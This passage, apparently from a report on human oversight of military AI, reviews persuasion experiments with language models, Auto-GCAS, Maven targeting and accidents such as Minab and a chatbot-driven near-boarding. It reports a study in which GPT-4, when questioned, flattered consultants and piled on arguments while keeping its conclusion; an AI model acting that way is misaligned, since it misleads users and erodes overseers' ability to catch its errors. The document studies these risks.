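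A military model with the same habits might praise a commander's plan first and only later mention that the target is probably a school. The remedy is to state the disagreement first and plainly, but frequent blunt objections would be tiresome. Mirsky notes that people may find a machine's questions intrusive when they are frequent or badly timed.

### Arguing for the wrong answer

To test whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones, researchers need questions with known answers and a machine that argues for both sides. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of the 888 quiz takers in the main experiment, 180 worked alone and the rest chatted with a partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, a random draw determined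 whether the partner argued for the right answer or the wrong one.

Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them. The instructions warned quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful. Quiz takers could not search the web, so apart from that input they had only what they already knew. A follow-up experiment used another model, DeepSeek v3, and some different questions, which explain why people working alone scored higher than in the first experiment.

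| Partner | Correct when alone | Correct when partner argued for the right answer | Correct when partner argued for the wrong answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 34% | 23% |

The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the net change as a share of the answers that people working alone got wrong or right. Claude shifted people's answers more than the human partners did in both directions. Its true arguments corrected wrong answers about 1.9 times as often as its false arguments turned right answers wrong. The ratio was about 2.4 for human partners and about 1.4 for DeepSeek. By this measure, the models persuaded more people than the human partners did, but being persuaded by a model was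 a weaker sign that the argument was true. Even these ratios may overstate how reliably persuasion indicated the truth, because people who would have been wrong on their own were probably less sure of their answers and easier to persuade.

The quiz also measured versions of the two rates that determine whether an operator's overrides do any good. Quiz takers went against Claude's argument 55.1 percent of the time when it was wrong and 17.6 percent when it was right. They were therefore about three times as likely to disagree when Claude was wrong, compared with eight times for the imaginary operator in the earlier example.

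Suppose an operator with the quiz takers' rates supervised 1,000 strike recommendations, with a wrongful strike again counting as five times as harmful as a missed target. If the machine were 90 percent accurate, the operator would reduce the harm from 500 units to about 383. If it were 99 percent accurate, the operator would increase the harm from 50 units to about 197. A targeting officer is unlikely to match these rates exactly, because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time in the quiz, and people would presumably trust a partner more if it were nearly always right.

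Without a partner, people would have disagreed with a wrong answer 70 percent of the time and with a right one 30 percent of the time. Claude's arguments therefore reduced both kinds of disagreement, and reduced disagreement with right answers by a larger proportion. A persuasive machine that is usually right can improve decisions overall and still leave fewer people able to stop it when it is wrong.

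Quiz takers became harder to persuade as the quiz progressed. Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human partners and lost about one point with each question. Nearly all of the measurable decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had remained at least 80 percent confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they went along with Claude dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. The same experience with a human partner made no significant difference.

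This is encouraging, but people could catch Claude only on questions they could already answer. An operator who knows no more about a vehicle than the drone's software does will not be able to catch the software this way, and may never learn whether the last strike hit a tank.

Wording may also have contributed. Claude wrote an average of about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for human partners. Its use of absolute terms such as "completely" was correlated with greater success, though it may not have caused it. A designer could easily forbid such words in a military system.

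Claude argued for wrong answers because it was instructed to, but a model can also defend its own mistakes. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used OpenAI's GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model added statistics that supported it. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be more open, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

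Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 may be those who tried to check the model's work. Stephen Downes, a commentator on educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer. The second objection is serious, because neither a consultant nor a model does anything wrong by arguing for one of several reasonable brands. As Walsh describes it, the study also catalogs the model's tactics but does not count how often consultants accepted an error.

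It does show why asking a machine whether it is sure is a poor test. The reply isn't independent information, however detailed it is. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat. They also suggest using other language models as critics, but this would help only as far as the critics make different mistakes.

### Volume and speed

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people unusually good at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Across the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, compared with 8.3 points for debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions and 6.9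 for professional canvassers. Among participants initially opposed to the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders.

The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed an AI to human speed and limited it to messages of human length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against the unrestricted version. Those debaters had shifted opinions by 9.7 points, so an AI with these limits is still persuasive.

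Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. This is close to the case in the earlier decision model where an objection's eloquence is no evidence that it is correct.

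These participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds, and questions of policy opinion have no right answer. Another experiment put a small amount of real money at stake by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

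When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring in politics, where people can change their minds again before they vote, but less so in war, where a commander who accepts an argument for a strike may act on it within the hour.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the policy (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). However, general knowledge of a subject is different from evidence about the case at hand, and none of these experiments gave participants a second source comparable to a scout near the vehicle.

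### The missing military experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how military personnel respond when a system argues against an order they have given. In the closest experiment, cadets reconsidered a war dilemma after reading their assistant's advice, but they had made a choice rather than given an order. The West Point aircraft test offered advice without arguments. Civilian experiments fill only part of this gap, and their results apply better to some military settings than to others.

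The results on long conversations are most relevant to headquarters, where staff discuss target lists for hours and might well use a chatbot to do it. At 250 words a minute, an officer would need more than a minute to read one of the AI's 294-word replies, and an operator with four seconds could read about 17 words. An interceptor crew would therefore see a short warning at most. It would contain too few claims to overwhelm them, but they would have no time to check those claims. It is unknown whether people under such pressure give way more or less often than the quiz takers.

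Rank could make an operator either more or less likely to override a machine's objection. The students with the towers answered to nobody who cared whether they relented. A lieutenant who let a machine's objection stop a colonel's order would have to explain why, and might find it easier to insist, as Bartneck's participants did with a scientist watching. But a lieutenant who already had doubts might welcome the objection as a respectable reason to delay.

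Arkin's design requires two people to approve a positive override. If both read the same persuasive text from the same machine, they may make the same mistake, so the second officer may add less protection than it appears. The second officer would be a better check if he or she looked at the evidence before seeing the machine's argument.

Training probably helps, though the West Point results don't show how much. The quiz suggests that people become more skeptical after catching a machine in an error. Exercises could deliberately give officers that experience, using known targets and immediate feedback. But a badly designed exercise might teach officers to distrust the machine's good objections along with its bad ones.

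The harm from persuasion also depends on what the machine argues for. An operator who yields too easily to a machine that argues only for restraint will mostly miss targets. The same weakness is far more dangerous if the machine can also argue for strikes. With an interceptor, however, holding fire could be the deadlier choice, because it may let an incoming weapon through.

In a useful experiment, officers would issue both good and bad orders in a simulation, and the machine would object to each kind at a known rate. Researchers could vary the time available, whether a superior had confirmed the order, and whether the objection included a claim the officer could check against another source. They would need to record how often officers withdrew bad orders after sound objections and good orders after mistaken ones.

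## Fielded systems in routine use

The same people use a fielded system for years, whereas experiments last minutes or at most months. The best-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), a safety system on US fighters that takes the controls from the pilot when it predicts a crash into the ground and returns them when the danger has passed. Much less is public about targeting software and attack drones, and most of it comes from the people who build or use them.

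### How Auto-GCAS decides

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or fixate on a target. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the manufacturer Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS*. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the warnings were prone to false alarms and useless to an unconscious pilot, and that even an alert pilot could misread one or make the wrong maneuver.

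Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. It uses this comparison, navigation data and the aircraft's known performance to find the last moment when a pull-up would still clear the ground. If that moment is about to pass, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands back control. This is level 3 in Mirsky's scheme, where a machine takes control from a person for a limited time.

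The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, their second that it not interfere with the mission, and their third that it prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because pilots may switch off a system they find a nuisance, and it can't protect them when it's off.

To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The results gave what the designers call a nuisance budget, the time between when pilots would no longer consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance and when the hardest possible pull-up would just clear the ground. Earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height, which ignores how fast the ground is approaching.

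Acting late also makes the system more accurate. Suppose alert pilots almost always pull up at least 1.5 seconds (an invented figure) before the last possible moment. If an aircraft is still diving one second before that moment, its pilot is probably unconscious or unaware of the danger. The pilot's failure to act is therefore evidence that the system should intervene.

Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests were independent and resembled ordinary flying, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.2 percent. The tests are weaker evidence of how often the system would interrupt a pilot who is not in danger.

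### Overriding it or switching it off

The pilot can override Auto-GCAS, according to Lockheed Martin, and can also switch it off. At first some units flew with it off. The U.S. Air Force's *F-16—Operations Procedures* (2026) now requires pilots to turn it on for every flight, and tells them to turn it off only if a known malfunction affecting flight safety requires it. Each wing writes local rules on when pilots should switch from the normal mode to one of the other two, and the manual's examples include air shows and close formation. The close formation example makes sense because a sudden climb could hit the aircraft alongside.

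Under the override rule, pilots should rarely intervene. An unnecessary pull-up usually wastes a few seconds and perhaps an attack run, while overriding a necessary one destroys the aircraft and probably kills the pilot. If the second harm is 1,000 times as great as the first, the pilot should override only when at least 99.9 percent sure that the system is wrong. A pilot who can plainly see that the aircraft will clear a ridge might be that sure.

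A disoriented pilot might feel as sure as one who is right. The U.S. Air Force manual calls spatial disorientation a leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. It usually happens at night or in cloud, when a pilot in a steep dive can feel that the aircraft is flying level. The system's navigation data don't depend on the pilot's senses, so they are better evidence in those conditions. In clear daylight, the pilot's view is a good independent check on the digital map, so the same pilot can be well placed to override the system at one point in a flight and badly placed at another.

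### How pilots came to trust it

Fifteen test pilots told Lyons and colleagues what had shaped their trust in the system. Its avoidance of false alarms mattered most. They also valued its reliability, a pull-up that resembled the one they had learned in training, and two chevrons on the head-up display that move toward each other as a possible crash approaches. When the chevrons meet, the pilot knows the system is about to act.

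Test pilots know a system unusually well, so the same research group then studied operational pilots. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a presentation by a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarizes interviews and surveys from 2015 to 2018.

| Study year | Pilots interviewed | Pilots surveyed | Share who had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 142 | about 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
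| 2 | 131 | 100 | about 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 103 | 77 | about 34% | Very high and universal |

The yearly figures add up to 402 interviews and 319 survey responses, but Lyons puts the total at about 500 F-16 pilots, so many must have taken part more than once. The table therefore shows how opinion changed among F-16 pilots as a group, and the change could partly reflect who chose to answer each year.

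In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors added to the confusion. Even so, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, judged from that year's interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Pilots kept a healthy skepticism and often blamed faults on hardware rather than on the system. Having a specific cause to blame seems to have helped, because a pilot who knows why a fault occurred can predict when it might recur.

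Concern about a new kind of nuisance activation grew in the second year, yet trust rose. By the third year, engineers had a fix on the way and pilots could predict the problem. In a study cited by *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), one pilot expected that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Auto-GCAS made several mistakes, but pilots kept using it, perhaps because they understood the mistakes, but also because it was saving pilots' lives. The field study can't separate the two explanations.

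Lyons describes one save as a tipping point. A student pilot on an F-16 training flight in Arizona lost consciousness in a high-speed turn, and the aircraft dived until Auto-GCAS pulled it up. The head-up display recorded the episode, and the video became well known among pilots. By the third year, about two thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation. Their trust must have come mainly from training, other people's stories and a related function that recovers the aircraft when the pilot asks.

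A video of a save is good evidence that the system can work but poor evidence of how often it does. High trust carried little risk in this case anyway, because an unnecessary pull-up does so little harm. A famous video of a drone finding a hidden tank would be equally persuasive, but an operator it led to trust the drone too much might mistakenly kill a farmer.

Published counts of saves differ mainly because they come from different dates. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an article whose latest confirmed save was in July 2020. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. All three counts come from organizations that developed the system, but flight data and video make them easier to check than most such claims. If the pilot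 was unconscious and the aircraft was diving, it would almost certainly have crashed without the system. Other saves could be harder to judge, since an alert pilot might have pulled up in time.

The claim that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes is less certain than the saves, because it is based on comparing the system's design with past accidents, and pilots may fly differently once they have the system. Ho and colleagues found signs that the chevrons might change how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues warn that overconfident pilots could fly more aggressively or use the chevrons to judge how low they can go, which would make the system less protective than claimed.

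When units could choose whether to fly with the system on, their choice was some evidence of how much they trusted it. The manual now requires them to use it, so its use is much weaker evidence of trust.

### Maven and a thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on a shared map and marks objects that may be targets. Staff check the marked objects, add what they know and send selected targets to a commander, who decides whether to strike. Because Maven is a decision-support system, the commander can override it by not approving a target.

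Showing reviewers everything in one place saves time but can weaken their review. A reviewer who sees the software's label, the image it labeled and a list of related reports may seem to have three independent pieces of evidence. If the reports were listed because they matched the label, the reviewer may have only one independent piece of evidence.

Software can greatly shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cheap drones and AI-driven target identification have cut this time from days to minutes in Ukraine. That estimate covers the drones and the software together and doesn't measure the effect of Maven, which would also depend on how many aircraft and missiles are within reach and how many people have to approve each strike.

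US Central Command claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran in early 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. The article says that AI-assisted systems helped achieve this pace but doesn't name them or estimate their contribution. The number therefore describes the output of the whole force, including aircraft and missiles that were ready before the war began.

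A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The table illustrates the review time this allows at invented staffing levels. It assumes that targets arrive evenly, each gets one review, and every reviewer works without pause and is replaced at the end of a shift. The last column assumes that reviewers consider three candidates for every target the force strikes.

| Reviewers on duty at all times | Time per target if all are struck | Time per candidate if one in three is struck |
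|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |

Fifty reviewers could examine each candidate target with some care, but hiring more doesn't help if one commander must approve every strike. At 30 seconds each, approving a thousand targets would take more than eight hours, so the commander would have to rely on the reviewers, delegate approvals or approve targets in groups.

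In a planned campaign, staff may have chosen and checked many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. Ten analysts working eight hours a day for 30 days could spend 2.4 hours on each of a thousand targets, so a high number of strikes on the first day does not prove that reviews were hasty. However, a building's use can change between the review and the strike. New targets that appear later in a war get no such advance review, so the table is a better guide for them. A daily total can't show how carefully anyone checked a particular target, such as the school in Minab that a strike hit during the same war.

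### Drones without a link

Commanders in Ukraine have a strong reason to want drones that need no operator nearby. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Ukraine's defense minister wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, and ultimately wants the drones to be fully autonomous. Remote control would protect operators, but their overrides would depend on longer communication links, which Russian forces try to jam.

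Many drones get around jamming by using software for part of the flight, such as navigation or the final approach to a target. The Cipher Brief says that full autonomy remains rare and that most systems keep an operator in or on the loop. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cuts human control. Together, the two sources support a general trend, but neither documents a particular strike.

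Homeland Security Newswire describes an incident, reported in June 2026, in which Ukrainian forces are said to have used ten "Terminator" drones to identify and attack targets without a human in the loop. The Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that the drones had lost their communications link and relied on onboard AI. The attack reportedly killed Russian soldiers. This account comes from a developer of the technology, and confirming it would require the drones' logs or video and evidence that no one had selected the targets before launch.

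In the other incident, in July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The wreckage contained cameras and a chip made by the American company Nvidia, but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian air defense commanders concluded that the drone had operated fully autonomously.

Physical evidence makes this case stronger than the developer's claim. If the drone really had no antenna, nobody could have called it off after launch. But that wouldn't show that software chose the people the drone killed. Someone could have programmed the drone to hit a fixed location and used the cameras only for navigation, or the software could have mistaken one object for another near a chosen target. An explosion could also have destroyed an antenna, so investigators would want to compare the wreck with an intact drone of the same model.

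When an operator cannot override a drone in flight, the last human decision is the launch. Before launching, the operator must judge what the drone might meet in flight, including people who are not there yet. The outcome is fairly predictable for a strike on a fixed radar a few minutes away, but much less so for a search for vehicles along a road used by refugees, even with the same drone and accuracy.

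An unreliable link has a similar, smaller effect. In the earlier example, the operator supervising a 90 percent accurate machine let through 20 wrongful strikes in 1,000 recommendations. If jamming cuts the link on 40 percent of flights and the drone then carries out the strike, the number of wrongful strikes rises to 52. If a wrongful strike still counts as five times as bad as a missed target, total harm rises from 190 units to 314. This assumes that the machine is equally accurate with and without a link. An enemy is likely to concentrate jammers and camouflage in the same places, in which case operators would be unable to override the machine where it made the most mistakes.

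Designers can reduce this harm by having a drone abandon its attack when the link fails, but then an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. Some governments are reconsidering how much human control to require. According to Semafor, British defense officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets.

### Missing records of overrides

None of these accounts of Auto-GCAS, the Iran strikes or Ukraine's drones includes the number of times operators overrode a system or the share of those overrides that were right. They therefore cannot be used to test the decision model's central prediction, that the same operator's overrides do less good as a machine improves. Routine use has shown that pilots will accept a machine that takes the controls and that their trust can survive errors they understand, but it has not shown whether operators intervene at the right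 times.

Much of the evidence needed to judge Auto-GCAS activations and pilots' attempts to override them should already exist. The U.S. Air Force manual requires units to report activations that probably prevented a crash, nuisance activations that seriously affected a mission, and errors that affected safety. For each event, units must save the system's log, the flight recorder data, and head-up display video from one minute before the event to 30 seconds after it. Engineers could use these data to work out whether an aircraft would have hit the ground if the pilot's override had succeeded, or if the system had not acted.

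The reporting rules don't list pilot overrides as a category. A pilot who correctly overrides a minor nuisance activation may have nothing to report, but every save must be reported. Counts based on these reports would therefore make activations look more useful, and overrides less common, than they are. To calculate a fair rate, the Air Force would need to count every activation, including the ones pilots barely noticed.

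A similar count for targeting software would be harder to make, because a cancelled strike leaves nothing to inspect. A force could keep watching a random sample of cancelled targets, but that would use drones that commanders want elsewhere. The force might also be reluctant to publish the results, since override rates broken down by target or terrain would show an enemy where the software is weak. An overall rate would reveal less, but would be nearly useless without a count of the wrong recommendations that operators accepted.

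## Accidents and near misses

After an accident, investigators can often tell whether the machine or the people were wrong, because they can recover the system's recordings and interview its crew. The best-known cases predate modern AI. Some of the 2026 cases involve modern AI and others may, but most of what is known about them comes from anonymous officials.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of harm caused by algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

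The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The ship's data tapes showed that the aircraft climbed steadily along a commercial air route and transmitted a civilian transponder code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending and transmitting a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry suggested that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

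When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its Aegis system displayed the aircraft's position, altitude and codes. The crew had to work out what the aircraft was, so they had no automated identification to override. Investigators thought that stress had played a large part, and that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The code that the crew linked to an F-14 may have come from a military plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner had just left, because an operator had kept the ship's interrogator aimed there. Aegis also showed altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing.

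The flight lasted about seven minutes. The captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time, had roughly 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

Of the four outcomes, this is closest to a wrong override, because people replaced correct data with a mistaken belief and fired. But it is a poor example of algorithm aversion, since the operators seem to have thought they were reporting what Aegis showed. A clearer display of whether the aircraft was climbing might have helped them, whereas telling them to trust the system more would not have.

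### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, it misclassified two allied aircraft as missiles, and its crews did not correct the error.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery interrogated the aircraft and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had little independent information because their communications with other units were limited.

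On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer at a command post ordered the launchers to a ready state while the system was in automatic mode. The system then fired, although the officer had not meant the order as permission to shoot. A human order still preceded the firing, but its effect depended on a setting that the officer did not have in mind.

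In both cases the crew wrongly relied on the system, but the mistake of the battery crew that shot down the Tornado is easy to understand. If the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. If the deaths of a battery crew and an aircrew are equally bad, then under the override rule they should have held fire only if the system was more likely wrong than right, and they had no sense of how likely that was. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion and the Iraqi air force did not fly at all, so nearly every aircraft in the sky was friendly, and there was good reason to doubt a report of an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Iraq did fire ballistic missiles, which made the classification in the second case more believable.

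John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, examined why crews were unprepared to doubt the system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation had turned operators from controllers into supervisors, and that the Army had wrongly assumed supervisors needed less skill. Training consisted largely of drills in routine procedures. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews had not learned to recognize when it did. The British board similarly criticized training for concentrating on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

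Hawley's argument is awkward for armies that buy automation to save on people, because someone who only steps in when a machine fails needs to understand both the task and the machine but gets little practice at either. His explanation fits the two shootdowns well, though other causes, such as the failed transponder and poor communications, would have made the Tornado hard to save even for an expert crew with a minute to spare.

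### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) states that Petrov decided not to alert them, but Petrov said in later interviews that he called them and reported a false alarm.

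Petrov was right to override the warning, even though the system had rated it as highly reliable. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flame of rocket engines. His reasons were that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

The rarity of nuclear attacks also supported his judgment. Suppose a surprise attack comes on one night in 100,000 and the satellites raise a false alarm on one in 1,000. Even if the system never missed a real attack, 99 percent of its warnings would be false. Very few machines are accurate enough for a warning alone to establish that something so unlikely is happening.

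Petrov's reasoning could have been wrong. An attacker who knew that the Soviet Union expected hundreds of missiles might have begun with five. Petrov later said that he had been far from certain. He also had no power to launch anything, and the officers above him might have doubted the warning too, so the evidence does not establish that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

### The school in Minab

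On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. By June, Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, had identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media have given higher totals.

US records described the building as military. People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied this label and that officers at US Central Command had used the agency's outdated data to create the strike coordinates. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images show that the watchtowers came down,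 new entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The school also had a website, as Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* notes, so independent information was easy to find.

In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know it was a school.

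Alerts in the target-development platform marked old records for checking, according to CNN reporting summarized in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, and had not reached many fixed sites before the strikes began. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

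If these accounts are right, two of the four outcomes occurred in the same strike. Following the incorrect target record was wrong reliance, and dismissing the correct alert was a wrong override. Asking only whether the commanders trusted the software too much or too little will miss one of these errors.

The alert was also weak evidence, because it showed that a record was old but not that a building had become a school. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 targets had such an alert and six of those 600 were no longer military. Only 1 percent of the alerts would point to a real mistake, and cancelling all 600 strikes could look unreasonable to a commander at the start of a war. But analysts could check the targets instead. At half an hour each, 600 checks would take 300 hours, or less than four eight-hour days for ten analysts, and strikes on fixed buildings can usually wait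 that long.

### What part AI played in Minab

The military used Maven, the targeting software described earlier, throughout the campaign, but that does not establish that Maven caused this error. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data software were to blame. The officials said new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. Bloomberg later reported, in an article carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, that investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery.

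Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, called the Bloomberg reporting wrong and said that human error was the likely cause. Palantir has an interest in that conclusion because it makes Maven. As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not released its report, and officials intended to hold it until at least after the November midterm elections.

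Accounts of the language model's role also differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows that Claude suggested the school as a target.

Out-of-date data is therefore the best-supported cause, and several news organizations have reported it from their own sources. It is unclear whether software put the school on the list, or whether officers skipped a check because they trusted the software. Old data can cause such a strike without any AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting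 airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

AI might still have contributed indirectly. When software lets staff prepare more targets in a day, more old records reach the commander for approval unless checking speeds up too. Fewer people were available to do that checking. According to Aydogan, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection center, told the Associated Press that cuts there had stopped work on updating lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

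According to Keating, Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. Sankar said the company had built additional AI to double-check work outside the part of the process the company controls. He also said one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks.

The new checks will help more if they use information independent of the old record, because software that rereads that record will confirm the same mistake. Recent satellite pictures would provide such information, as would the automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps that some targeting experts have proposed. That comparison could have identified the school in Minab, but an enemy might respond by adding false schools to public maps, so a person would still have to examine the mismatches. Neither Keating's article nor Sankar's remarks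 include the number of outdated records the new checks find.

### The Chinese cargo ship

The outdated record in Minab had a known origin, but in another case from the same war, commanders did not know that part of their intelligence came from a chatbot. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

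According to those sources, an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst accepted this, used AI again to put the findings into a standard report and sent it out. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation.

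The analyst wrongly relied on the system, and the officials who stopped the boarding correctly overrode it. They had enough time because a cargo ship is slow, although none of the accounts includes the exact amount of time they had.

The report's standard format suggested to the commanders that an analyst had weighed the sources. If the report had identified the conclusion as a chatbot's, someone might have checked the manifest before the aircraft took off. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

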